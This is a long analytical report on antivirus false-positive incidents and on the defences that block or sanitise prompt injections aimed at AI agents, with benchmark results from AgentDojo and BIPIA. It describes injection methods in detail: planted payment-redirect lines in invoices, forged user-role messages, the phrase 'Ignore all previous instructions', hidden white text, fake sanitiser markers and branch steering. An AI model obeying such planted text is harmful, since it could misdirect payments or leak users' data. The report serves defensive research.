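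On 30 April 2026, an update made Microsoft Defender flag genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware and, on some computers, remove them (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). DigiCert issues certificates that computers use to check websites and software, and Windows stores its root certificates, which vouch for the others. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* reports that Microsoft was trying to detect malicious certificates after a security incident at DigiCert but wrote the rule too broadly.

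This time the correction also covered the removed items. In a statement for DigiCert, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, Hanspal (2026) wrote that any removed certificates should return automatically once Defender had updated. But some people had already believed the alert and lost hours reinstalling their operating systems, and restoring the certificates could not recover that time.

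On 2 September 2026, a fault in Microsoft's central system for rating web addresses made Google Search links look malicious, so its Safe Links feature stopped people from opening them from emails and Teams messages. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that the fault took about seven and a half hours to fix and that the number of affected users is unknown. Microsoft corrected the rating centrally but warned that the correction would take time to spread. The fault deleted no files that needed restoring, so the remaining harm was the time people had spent unable to open the links.

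York University (2025) told its staff and students about another false alarm involving svchost.exe. On 26 and 27 November 2025, Defender had wrongly reported threats involving that file and PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. Computers showed repeated notifications, and some webcams may have stopped working. Most computers could still receive the corrected update automatically, so York didn't need to send technicians to each one.

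### What false-alarm tests count

Laboratories routinely test antivirus products for smaller mistakes. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products in March against 10,000 malware samples and a separate set of clean files. The products stopped between 99.09% and 99.98% of the malware and raised between 2 and 54 false alarms, averaging 14. The table compares some products' results with their results in AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025).

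| Product | False alarms, September 2025 | False alarms, March 2026 | Malware missed out of 10,000, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 3 | 7 |
| McAfee | 46 | 14 | 3 |
| F-Secure | 45 | 19 | 2 |
| K7 | 8 | 24 | 41 |
| Trend Micro | 6 | 8 | 91 |
| Panda | 85 | 54 | 83 |

Products that raised more false alarms did not reliably protect better. Panda had the most false alarms and one of the worst protection scores. F-Secure missed one fewer malware sample than Kaspersky but raised 17 more false alarms. AV-Comparatives lowers the award of any product that raises more than ten false alarms, so F-Secure received a lower award than Microsoft despite stopping slightly more malware.

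These are counts, not false positive rates, because the laboratory doesn't give the number of clean files. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) counts several wrongly flagged files from one application as one false alarm. The laboratory leaves out highly questionable tools, such as programs for cracking software licences, and files that nobody seems to use any more. It also estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged file, from fewer than a hundred to millions, but it doesn't base the award on that estimate alone.

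A test like this is unlikely to catch a mistake like McAfee's. AV-Comparatives says that false alarms on files with hundreds of thousands of users rarely appear, because vendors have usually listed those files as safe or fix the error very quickly. It still counts mistakes on obscure files because the same faulty rule could later match an important one. That seems a reasonable precaution, but a low score can't rule out a bad update the following week. Microsoft had three false alarms in March, about eight weeks before the DigiCert update.

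Some products also made the same mistakes. F-Secure and TotalAV, which both use a detection engine from Avira, had identical lists of 19 false alarms in March. The previous September, they and Avira's own product had the same 45. Fortect also uses Avira's engine but had only ten false alarms in March, so sharing an engine doesn't always produce the same false alarms.

Products with unrelated engines can make the same mistake too. In March, 15 of the 20 products wrongly flagged a harmless package called Thinkgrinder. The package may share a feature with malware that many engines look for. Some vendors may also have copied other products' results, since AV-Comparatives says that some increasingly assume a file is malicious because other products detect it. In either case, detection by a second product is weaker evidence than it appears.

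### Small errors and shared errors

When antivirus software wrongly flags a little-used program, a few people lose some time and the vendor corrects the rule. Such errors happen often, and the total time lost grows fairly steadily with the number of files the software checks. A faulty update, however, makes the same error on many computers on the same day.

A hypothetical detector that checks 100,000 harmless inputs a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them would block 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. If a bad update made it block everything for one day, it would block 100,000 harmless inputs, almost as many as its ordinary errors would in three years. A company that had measured only the 0.1% error rate would expect far fewer wrongly blocked inputs.

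The harm per error can also rise when errors happen together. Michigan's staff could share computers because two-thirds of them still worked. If all 25,000 had failed, staff would have had none to share, and technicians would have had three times as many to repair. In the cost model, the loss from a wrongly blocked input would then depend on how many others the detector had blocked at the same time, instead of being a fixed amount.

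### Infections that never happened

Famous failures can make automatic blocking look worse than it is. Journalists report it when thousands of computers fail within hours, and the vendor has to explain the cause. A blocked virus may leave only a line in a log, and nobody knows how much damage it would have done.

The university hospital in Maastricht experienced both kinds of harm within weeks. Computable reported that a virus hit the hospital in March 2010 and that in April the hospital sent McAfee's faulty update to about 1,800 computers. The update damaged only the XP Service Pack 3 computers in the outpatient clinics. Staff stopped automatic updates as soon as the first computers failed and avoided many problems by working through the night. Without knowing how much harm each event caused, we can't tell whether the hospital would have been better off with slower updates.

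Laboratory tests fill part of this gap by showing that antivirus products stop nearly all the malware in a chosen set. The tests can't show how many of those samples a hospital would have encountered in a year, or how much damage each would have done.

Many false positives also go unrecorded. *Glitch in antivirus software troubles PC users* (Robertson, 2009) described a retired computer consultant who needed about six hours to recover after CA's antivirus software quarantined parts of Windows. CA stressed that the files were recoverable and said that minor false positives happen periodically. Nobody adds up these smaller losses, so there is no reliable total for either the benefit of blocking or the full harm it causes.

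### Staged release, protected files and rollback

A vendor or company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small group of computers first, watching for problems, and then sending it to the rest. One of Bruneau's readers already did this with a test group and wrote that it had served them well.

A test group can catch a fault only if it includes some of the computers the fault affects. If a fault affects 0.5% of computers, a random group of ten has about a 95% chance of missing it, and a group needs about 600 computers for a 95% chance of catching it. At Michigan, where 32% of the computers failed, a random group of ten would have had about a 98% chance of catching the fault. A vendor can do better than a random sample by including every common version of Windows and every setting that changes how the software scans. McAfee's altered test environment lacked this coverage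 for XP Service Pack 3.

Delaying updates leaves computers unprotected against the newest malware. Jason Miller of the security company Shavlik told Prince that vendors often release several updates a day, so some companies couldn't test each one in time. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, thought companies didn't need to test every update fully but that it was prudent to wait a few hours for reports of trouble. The 404 Tech Support account raises a problem with this advice: if every customer waits for someone else to find the fault, nobody finds it. A vendor can avoid this by choosing which customers get an update first.

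The same account suggests counting how many detections come from the latest definitions. A company can delay new definitions by four hours with little added risk if they almost never catch anything in that time. If they often do, the delay could do more harm than an occasional bad update.

A list of protected files stops the software from removing something essential even if a bad rule reaches every computer. McAfee promised such a list for critical system files. But a simple version could create a new weakness. One of Bruneau's readers had told the software not to scan anything called svchost.exe, a process that malware often injects itself into (Krebs on Security, 2010).

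A safer list would identify each genuine file by its cryptographic hash, so an altered file with the same name would not qualify. The vendor would have to update the list whenever Windows changed. The list would protect only what someone had thought to include, so a list of system programs would not have saved the shortcuts in 2023 or the DigiCert certificates in 2026. For essential files, the software could also raise an alert and leave the file in place until someone had checked it.

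Rollback means returning to the previous version of the definitions. McAfee's console could already do this, but only for computers it could reach. A better design would let each computer go back to its previous definitions and restore its own quarantined files after a failed restart, without the network. Restoring the files matters because correcting the rule after the 2023 failure did not bring back people's shortcuts. The quarantine may also contain real malware, so the software should restore only the files that the faulty rule removed.

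### One detector in front of many agents

The failures above involved ordinary computers, so applying their lessons to AI agents is an inference. Agents at many companies may rely on the same detector, which its vendor updates centrally. If an update made the detector mistake ordinary payment instructions for prompt injections, every agent that uses it and pays invoices could stop receiving those instructions on the same morning. Testing the previous version would not reveal the error.

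Hospital staff could return to paper because they still knew how to do the work. A company that uses agents to process its invoices may have few employees who can take over at short notice. Its agents might also make the failure harder to notice by reporting that no invoices had arrived.

Recovery should be easier in one respect, because a detector for text can withhold an input without deleting it. A company that keeps the originals can send them to its agents again once the vendor has corrected the detector, though this would not help with tasks that couldn't wait.

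The vendor could also test a new version with less risk than McAfee's customers faced. It could run both versions on real inputs and record the new one's verdicts while the old one still decided what to block. If the share of flagged invoices rose from 1% to 30%, someone could investigate before any agent lost an invoice. The vendor would have to measure each kind of work separately, because a fault in invoices alone could disappear in an average that includes millions of web pages. Testing would also delay agents' protection against new attacks.

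Protected lists would be harder to adapt because a hash identifies one exact file, while honest invoices differ in wording, amount and account number. The vendor could instead keep a set of routine inputs that every new version must let through, including harmless tool outputs such as the "Password updated." message that PIGuard flagged. This would catch gross errors without exempting messages from a supplier whose mailbox a thief might control.

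Buying a second detector from another company may help less than expected. If both companies trained their detectors on similar attacks, both could wrongly flag the same invoice, much as 15 antivirus products flagged Thinkgrinder. Requiring both to agree before blocking would then prevent few false alarms, and it would let through any attack that either one missed.

If flags suddenly rise, the defence could also automatically return to the previous version of the detector. Switching detection off would be more dangerous, because an attacker could send hundreds of obvious injections to trigger the switch and then send the real one. A rise in flags can also mean a real wave of attacks, so someone would need to check a sample of the flagged inputs before deciding which version was right.

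McAfee's failure suggests that employees also need a way to restore the detector's previous version without relying on an agent or on anything the detector screens. A company might use an agent to maintain its other systems, and that agent might read the vendor's repair instructions through the faulty detector. If the instructions quoted the phrase that caused the false alarms, the detector could block them too.

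## How text is rewritten before an AI agent reads it

A defence could remove only the phrase that looks like an attack from a page of repair instructions, instead of blocking the whole page. But it could also remove a step the repair needs, or miss a real attack on another page. How often it makes either mistake depends largely on how it decides what to remove.

The simplest rewriter is a language model prompted to paraphrase the text, but that model has to read the planted line too. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, tested paraphrasing as one of nine existing defences. The paraphrasing model carried out the planted task in 82.7% of cases. The defence still scored well, because the command never reached the main model. Datta and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable if the paraphrasing model has no tools.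 In the invoice example, though, even a paraphraser without tools could report as fact that the printer has changed banks, and the thief's request would still reach the agent.

Most newer methods therefore restrict what the rewriter can produce. Some allow it only to delete text or replace it with a marker, and others allow it only to fill in fixed fields.

### Deleting the words a model obeys

PISanitizer, the defence by Geng and colleagues, finds planted commands by letting a helper model obey them. It takes only the untrusted text as input, without the user's request. The helper is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the agent itself can run on any other model. The procedure has five steps:

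1. PISanitizer gives the helper the text and tells it to do anything the text says.
2. The helper produces a single token. PISanitizer records the attention weights, which indicate how strongly the helper drew on each token of the text to produce it.
3. For each token of the text, PISanitizer averages the weights within each layer of the model and keeps the highest of these averages as the token's score.
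4. It smooths the scores along the text, finds the peaks and merges peaks that are close together, because a planted command is usually one continuous passage.
5. It deletes the passage with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. It then starts again, up to five times in all, in case the text contains several commands.

The output is the original text without the deleted passages.

Telling the helper model to obey an attacker carries little risk because the helper has no tools and nobody uses its answer. The instruction also makes the deletions more accurate. When Geng and colleagues gave the helper the user's question instead, its attention went to the words that answered the question, and PISanitizer deleted some of them. On a test of questions about several documents, the score without any attack fell from 0.59 to 0.42, whereas it stayed at 0.59 with the instruction to obey.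 Across six sets of harmless texts, PISanitizer deleted less than one token per text on average. When the texts contained attacks, it deleted about 90% of the planted tokens, and about 80% of what it deleted was planted.

A command that is more likely to control the agent is also more likely to attract the helper's attention, which is a problem for the attacker. Geng and colleagues tried to get around their own defence by automatically optimising the planted text for low attention, and putting ten Xs between each pair of tokens to break up peaks in attention. No more than 4% of these attacks succeeded.

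An attacker can still get past PISanitizer by not giving a command. Geng and colleagues describe a page that falsely states that a software package called MalHttp is the best for a certain job. A model asked to recommend a package may repeat this claim, and PISanitizer has no command to find. The thief in the invoice example could likewise write "Our account number is" followed by the thief's own number.

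### When the instruction is the content

Geng and colleagues also ran PISanitizer on AgentDojo's tool outputs, with an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Measure | No defence | PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 82% | 71% |
| Utility under attack | 40% | 67% |
| Attack success rate | 48% | 3% |

PISanitizer stopped almost all the attacks and let the agent complete many more tasks when it was under attack. But when there was no attack, the agent completed fewer tasks with PISanitizer than without it. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 cases in which PISanitizer did harm, and in 11 of them the text contained a harmless instruction needed for the task. One of these 11 texts was the bill with a request to pay by bank transfer. The helper followed that request, so PISanitizer deleted it, as designed.

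The main difficulty in sanitising text for agents is that people often want the agent to read the instructions in it, such as those in a to-do list, a repair manual or a colleague's email asking for a meeting room. In the long-document tests, where models mostly answered questions or summarised reports, PISanitizer caused no measurable loss on harmless text. It did cause a loss on AgentDojo, because some of those tasks required the agent to act on what it read.

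If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, comparing each instruction with that request would expose a planted command to email the company's passwords to a stranger, but not one to pay the invoice into a different account.

The AgentDojo results also give rough values for the cost model. PISanitizer reduced the number of completed tasks by about 13%, and about 6% of previously successful attacks still worked. With these values, rewriting would have a cost of about 0.64 per flagged input in the invented case, compared with 0.92 for blocking. The harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags probably contain more instructions than average, so rewriting would damage them more. But it would have to destroy about 44% of their usefulness before blocking became the better choice.

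Running PISanitizer on every input is harder to justify. Even without a detector, rewriting everything in the invented case was worthwhile only if usefulness fell by less than about 9.5%. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark counts whole tasks while the cost model counts inputs, but it suggests that an agent that often has to follow written instructions should not use PISanitizer on everything it reads.

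Geng and colleagues suggest using PISanitizer to locate instructions without deleting them. A person or a security policy could then decide whether the agent may act on each one. This would keep the printer's bill intact, but someone would have to review the instructions or write the policy.

### Removing sentences that don't fit

Datta and colleagues built a sanitiser called SONAR that compares the text with the user's request. It uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A small model trained for this task outputs only three probabilities, so a planted command can't make it write anything or call a tool.

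SONAR splits the untrusted text into sentences and scores each one against the request in both directions. If the user asks for a summary of a report, a sentence about the company's revenue neither supports nor contradicts the request, but "Ignore all previous instructions" strongly contradicts it. SONAR marks a sentence as suspicious if its scores are unusual for that text or if the model classes it as a command. It compares scores within each text because a fixed cut-off would work poorly across different kinds of writing.

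An attack often spans several sentences, so SONAR also removes neighbouring sentences that fit the request poorly or are close in meaning to a suspicious one. This would catch a line such as "Here is my response", which looks harmless alone but may lead the agent to treat its task as finished. SONAR then joins the remaining sentences in their original order. When SONAR removed only the sentences it had first marked, 25% of one type of attack succeeded, compared with 1.4% for the full method.

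On BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in several kinds of text, SONAR cut the attack success rate for emails from 32.5% to 2%. For code, the rate fell from 83% but was still 15%. Datta and colleagues explain that SONAR depends on splitting text into sentences, which works badly for code. SONAR might have similar trouble with invoices, which consist mostly of item names, prices and account details.

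SONAR deletes the most suspicious sentence even when none stands out, unless the text has only one sentence, so it also removes content when there is no attack. In tests on harmless texts, which averaged only 2.2 sentences, this lowered the average score for completing the user's task by about four percentage points, which seems a small drop. The scores may understate the harm, because a language model awarded them mainly for whether the answer addressed the task, with less weight on whether its facts were right. For example, an agent can't pay an invoice if SONAR deletes the sentence containing the account number.

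Datta and colleagues found that changing SONAR's thresholds over a wide range didn't affect the results, because the planted sentences stood out sharply. But in that test the planted command told the model to output the word "Hacked!", which was unrelated to any user's task. A planted line about paying the printer would stand out much less from a genuine request to pay the printer. SONAR might still remove the planted line for being a command, but it would then probably remove the genuine request too. Datta and colleagues tested SONAR on collections of text tasks, not on AgentDojo, so their results don't show how often this would happen to a working agent.

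### Replacing known patterns with markers

The sanitiser in *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses fixed rules and no model. Several of the rules deal with forged roles. Agents receive a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and an attacker can format part of a web page to look like a new message from the user. SPILLWAY removes simple imitations of these labels and, when a forgery is more complete, replaces the whole forged message with a marker.

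It also puts a placeholder in place of three kinds of text:

- passages in the format of a known attack template
- text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call
- claims that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account number

The last rule closely fits the invoice example. If the thief's wording matched it, the agent would receive the real invoice with a placeholder in place of the planted line. The rule would also remove a genuine notice that the printer had changed banks, but that seems acceptable because an employee should check such a notice by phone anyway.

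The rule about text that addresses the agent does more damage because it removes everything from the matching words to the end of the tool result. If an attacker puts such words at the top of an email containing an invoice, the agent loses the whole invoice, just as if the defence had blocked the email.

An attacker can also reword a command until it no longer matches any rule, so Lim and colleagues added a separate check on the agent's actions. Before the agent sends money, a message or a file, SPILLWAY looks for the recipient in the user's request and in the dedicated fields that tools return, such as the sender field of an email. If the recipient appears only in free text, SPILLWAY blocks the action unless a fixed exception applies or a second model approves it.

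SPILLWAY keeps the text its sanitiser removes and prevents the judge from approving any recipient that appears in it. When Lim and colleagues switched off the sanitiser and a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account. With the sanitiser on, that account was in the removed text, so the judge could not approve it. This rule may allow sabotage, however. If the thief's planted line also quoted the printer's genuine account number, SPILLWAY might stop the judge from approving the real payment.

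Lim and colleagues tested the whole system on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks with three models. Under the benchmark's standard attack, no action went to an attacker's target. Average benign utility fell from 54.0% to 52.2%, and utility under attack rose from 41.7% to 47.4%.

These figures provide little evidence about the sanitiser's own effect on security, because the action check stopped every attack without it in a test with one of the models. Adding the sanitiser mainly helped the agent finish its work. Utility under attack rose by about ten percentage points in two of the four groups, because an agent that never reads the attacker's command doesn't waste steps trying to carry it out. In another test, where the attacker's own address was in the sender field, utility under attack was lower with the full system (54.8%) than with the action check alone (61.1%).

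One of the rules also recognises the template that AgentDojo's standard attack uses, so that attack is an easier test than a new one would be. Lim and colleagues therefore ran banking tasks with two sets of attacks that they had not used when writing the rules. At most 1.4% of those attacks succeeded.

### Converting tool results into fields

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), the agent chooses which fields to extract from tool results as it works. When the agent decides to call a tool, the model specifies the expected data, its format and any limits on the values, such as an age between 0 and 120. A further model call then extracts only that data from the result. For example, an agent that needs a colleague's email address gets the address without the description and comments stored beside it, where an attacker might have planted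 a command.

When a task needs a long piece of text, such as the body of an email to summarise, Yu and colleagues show the text to the model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they either reject the text or tell the model to remove the part that caused the call.

On AgentDojo, the combined method brought the success rate of the strongest attack below 1% with all three models tested, but benign utility fell from 84% to 45% with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Extracting fields without the additional check for long text kept it at 64%. Yu and colleagues found that the check made more errors with models that reason more deeply, because these models wrongly identified ordinary data as the cause of a tool call and removed it.

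The extraction model still has to read the attacker's text, and if a field accepts arbitrary text, a planted command could end up in it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, prevent this by restricting what types of data the fields accept. An isolated model reads the untrusted text and can return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. The software enforces these types, so the isolated model can't return a sentence even if the attacker's text instructs it to. Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way.

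| Agent | What the isolated model returns | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, defended | Attack success rate, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Meeting scheduling | Times the other person suggested, chosen from fixed slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Bug fixing | The type of bug, with numbers for the files and lines involved | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

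The attack success rate fell to zero for all three agents. The shopping and scheduling agents performed as well as before, because scores and time slots contained what they needed. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of the ordinary prose in which people explain what they expected and what went wrong when they report a bug. Jacob and colleagues had also spent considerable effort choosing the fields.

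### Why a date is safer than a sentence

Suppose the isolated model has to return an invoice's due date, and the software accepts only dates in the next year. The attacker can write anything in the email, but the agent will receive one of about 365 values. At worst, the company pays on the wrong day. A yes-or-no field allows only two values.

A single 500-character free-text field can undo the protection the other fields provide, because it has room for a complete command and several sentences of persuasion. If the company adds a "payment notes" field to its invoice record, the isolated model may copy the planted line into it, and the agent will read the line much as it would have in the original email.

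Several narrow fields together can cause the same problem. A long list of small numbers could spell out a sentence, with each number standing for a letter, and a capable model might decode it. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit the length of lists.

Even a narrow field can carry a false value, such as the thief's account number. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and a planted line gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and contains no command, so the defence lets it through. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their definition of prompt injection, so the zeros they report don't cover this kind of attack.

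A company can judge each field by the worst value the software would accept. It can limit the harm from a wrong date by restricting the range of dates, and check an amount against the original order. It needs the supplier's record to check the account number. If the agent already has that record, the safest choice is to leave the account number out of the converted email.

### Settling the steps before reading

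An agent that receives fixed fields still chooses its next step after seeing them. In a stricter design, the agent chooses its steps before anything reads the untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a planner model that has tools but never reads untrusted text. When the text needs processing, the planner calls an isolated model, which stores its answer in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to a tool but can't read its contents.

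For the printer's invoice, the planner might write three steps: find the printer's latest email, have the isolated model extract the amount and account number, and pay that amount to that account. The planted line can't add a fourth step, because the planner never reads it, but it can change the account number. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives a similar example, in which a planted line in a calendar can't make the agent send an extra email but can alter the content of an email it was already going to send.

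CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with this by checking the values as well as the steps. The planner turns the user's request into a short program. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before a tool call, it checks the values against security policies. A policy could forbid payments to an account number that came from an email unless the number matches the company's record. The thief would then fail even if the isolated model had believed the planted line.

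If those policies are too loose, they let the theft through, but if they are too strict, they would stop the first payment to every new supplier. Geng and colleagues consider them difficult to specify accurately, and add that defences of this kind don't suit some tasks, such as question answering and summarising.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes the whole plan before it sees the screen, including what to do if a button is missing or a window looks different than expected. An isolated model then looks at screenshots to answer questions written into the plan. The run stops if a further check finds signs of an attack.

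*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers agents that call other agents. Its design keeps untrusted text out of the instructions that one agent's planner sends to another's, so an attacker can't add new steps anywhere in the system. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches the agents follow, which the paper calls "branch steering". For example, if the plan is to pay urgent invoices immediately and send the rest to an employee for approval, an attacker can avoid the approval step by marking an invoice as urgent. The planner should therefore avoid any branch where untrusted data determines whether a check takes place.

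### Tasks that don't fit into fields

Conversion works when the designer or the agent knows in advance what the text should contain, as is usually the case with invoices, meeting times and product comparisons. It doesn't work for a customer's complaint, because the agent can't write a good reply from a category and a score out of ten. It also doesn't work for translating a contract, or for following a repair guide whose steps the agent doesn't know until it reads them.

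Planning in advance has a similar limit. If an employee tells the agent to do whatever a manager's email asks, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. The employee has in effect allowed the email's author to instruct the agent, and the remaining question is whether the manager wrote it.

Summaries are a partial exception because, as Jacob and colleagues explain, an isolated model can write one and pass it directly to the user without the planner reading it. Planted text might still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent do anything. If the agent has to use the summary to decide what to do next, however, the planted text can influence it again.

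Even an invoice can contain information that doesn't fit any of the fields, such as a note that half the order is still to come. The designer could add a yes-or-no field for whether the email contains anything important that the other fields leave out, and send the email to an employee when the answer is yes. An attacker could delay the payment by forcing a yes or hide the note by forcing a no, but an honest supplier's note would be much more likely to reach someone.

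### What each method needs

The methods need different information before they can start, and they differ in how much work they add.

| Method | What it needs to know | Extra work | Notice of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer | Nothing about the task, but it needs a helper model whose attention weights it can read | One token from the helper per pass, up to five passes | None |
| SONAR | The user's request | Several runs of a small classifier for each sentence | None |
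| SPILLWAY | Patterns of known attacks, and which tool fields contain recipients | No model calls for the sanitiser, and less than one call to the judge per task on average | Marker or placeholder for most removals |
| Tool result parsing | What data the agent expects from each tool | About two model calls per tool result, more for long text | None |
| Restricted fields | A set of fields designed for the task | At least one isolated model | The agent receives only the fields |
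| CaMeL | The steps of the task and the security policies | A planner, and isolated model calls to read text | The planner never reads the text |

The measured delays are short. PISanitizer took about 1.8 seconds for a text of several thousand tokens. SONAR took between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds, but its test texts averaged ten sentences or fewer, and the time grows with the number of sentences. SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task. But an agent that reads 50 long web pages in one task would spend about a minute and a half running PISanitizer, which is too long for a live chat.

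The knowledge each method needs is probably a bigger obstacle. PISanitizer works on any text without preparation, so it can't tell the printer's bill from an attack. Restricted fields and CaMeL protect much better against planted commands, but someone has to design the fields or policies for each kind of work. A company whose agent pays thousands of similar invoices can justify that effort more easily than someone whose personal assistant does something different every day.

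### Silent and marked removal

PISanitizer and SONAR join the remaining text after a deletion, so what the agent receives looks complete. Suppose the printer sends a genuine email that says, "Please don't pay this invoice yet, as we charged you twice for the paper." A sanitiser that removes commands could delete that sentence. The agent would then see what looks like an ordinary invoice, pay too much and tell the employee that everything had gone well. If the defence had blocked the email instead, the company would have paid late but not overpaid.

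The agent is unlikely to notice that a sanitiser has removed text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify text that had been removed from a document. The models did poorly, even though they were given both the original and the shortened version. An agent behind a sanitiser gets only the shortened version. The task was harder when less text was missing, so a single deleted sentence would probably be especially hard to notice, though newer models may do better.

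Putting a placeholder at each gap improved the models' results substantially. *AbsenceBench* suggests that models have trouble with missing text because their attention mechanism has nothing to attend to at a gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a related problem in models that check AI-written medical notes. These models can quote a sentence that shouldn't be in a note, but have nothing to quote when a sentence is missing. Placeholders can't help them, because anyone who knew where to put the placeholders would already know what was missing. A sanitiser can add placeholders in the right places because it makes the cuts itself.

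A marker should not repeat any of the suspicious text, just like the notice for a held email. The developer would also have to tell the agent to treat a marker near a payment request as a reason to ask, and probably to ignore one in a newsletter's footer.

Attackers could imitate the markers. An email might contain a fake notice saying that the sanitiser removed the account details and that the agent can find them on a certain web page. The sanitiser should therefore remove anything in the incoming text that resembles its own markers. It could also report its deletions in a part of the tool result that the email's author can't write to.

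Conversion also needs a notice, though a record made of fields has no natural place for a marker. The record could include a link to the original email for the employee. If the agent reports "I paid €1,200 to the printer" without mentioning that it saw only five fields, the employee has no reason to look for the note about the missing half of the order.

The employee should be able to open the original email, but the agent should not. If the agent sees a marker where text was removed and has a tool that opens raw emails, it may fetch the missing text and read the planted line. The defence has to cover every route to the same email, including search results, previews and forwarded copies. When the employee opens the original, the removed passage should be highlighted, because the thief wrote it in white type.

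## Blocking and rewriting compared on agent benchmarks

Most studies of sanitisers compare rewriting either with no defence or with other kinds of rewriting. A company choosing a response also needs to see how blocking and rewriting perform on the same tasks. Researchers can make this comparison on AgentDojo, which includes a blocking defence they can run beside their own.

### How AgentDojo scores a run

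AgentDojo simulates four workplaces. The agent's tools work on invented data, such as a mailbox of made-up messages, and the agent's actions change that data. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired each task with every goal from the same workplace.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
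| Team chat | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

That makes 629 tests, while more recent studies use 949. *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy listed in the US government's data catalogue, added office attacks that steal large amounts of data, and the main version later included them. Pairing eight new attack goals with the 40 office tasks would account for the extra 320 tests.

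In each test, the benchmark puts the planted text in the output of a tool that the agent needs for the user's task. One piece of code then compares the data before and after the run to check whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

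An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's whole goal. In one travel example, the goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one or the other but never both, so the attack success rate for that goal was 0%.

AgentDojo's standard detector is a small classifier from ProtectAI that checks every tool output and ends the run if it flags one. Liu groups it with defences that either drop the flagged output or stop the task and ask a person. Either way, the agent doesn't receive the flagged output. Since nobody in the benchmark can release it later, the defence is blocking, and AgentDojo doesn't test quarantine.

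### GPT-4o with the detector and with a sanitiser

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared this detector with their own sanitiser, a language model that receives both the user's request and the tool output. Its prompt labels the request as trusted and instructs the model to remove any injected instructions unrelated to the request, keep the output's format and leave personal information alone. The model returns a brief reason, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the output was safe, and the full cleaned text, but the agent receives only the cleaned text. They used the same prompt for every model and benchmark.

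Their main results for GPT-4o were:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector (block) | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitiser (rewrite) | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

On these figures, the sanitiser is better than the detector on all three measures. Under attack, the agent finishes more tasks with the sanitiser than with no defence. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but its benign utility was 53.6%.

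The rows don't all come from the same runs. The detector's figures match, to two decimal places, those Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. They used the original 629 tests and an earlier version of GPT-4o, which completed 69.0% of tasks without a defence, rather than 83.0%. Against that baseline, the detector reduced benign utility by about 28 percentage points, not 42.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also compared the defences on four models, using a similar standard attack. Each cell below gives benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate, in that order. "Marking" puts special symbols around each tool output and adds an instruction telling the agent not to obey anything between them. It is the closest of these defences to a warning.

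| Model | No defence | Detector | Sanitiser | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0 / 60.9 / 34.2% | 40.5 / 32.0 / 14.0% | 67.7 / 68.0 / 0.0% | 74.0 / 66.2 / 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.8 / 47.3 / 36.3% | 34.4 / 29.3 / 14.3% | 53.2 / 46.0 / 0.2% | 65.7 / 48.8 / 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.8 / 35.7 / 38.4% | 26.8 / 21.6 / 10.1% | 52.6 / 48.3 / 0.0% | 56.2 / 38.8 / 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7 / 25.9 / 21.0% | 23.0 / 17.1 / 7.4% | 38.1 / 33.5 / 0.6% | 44.1 / 29.6 / 17.3% |

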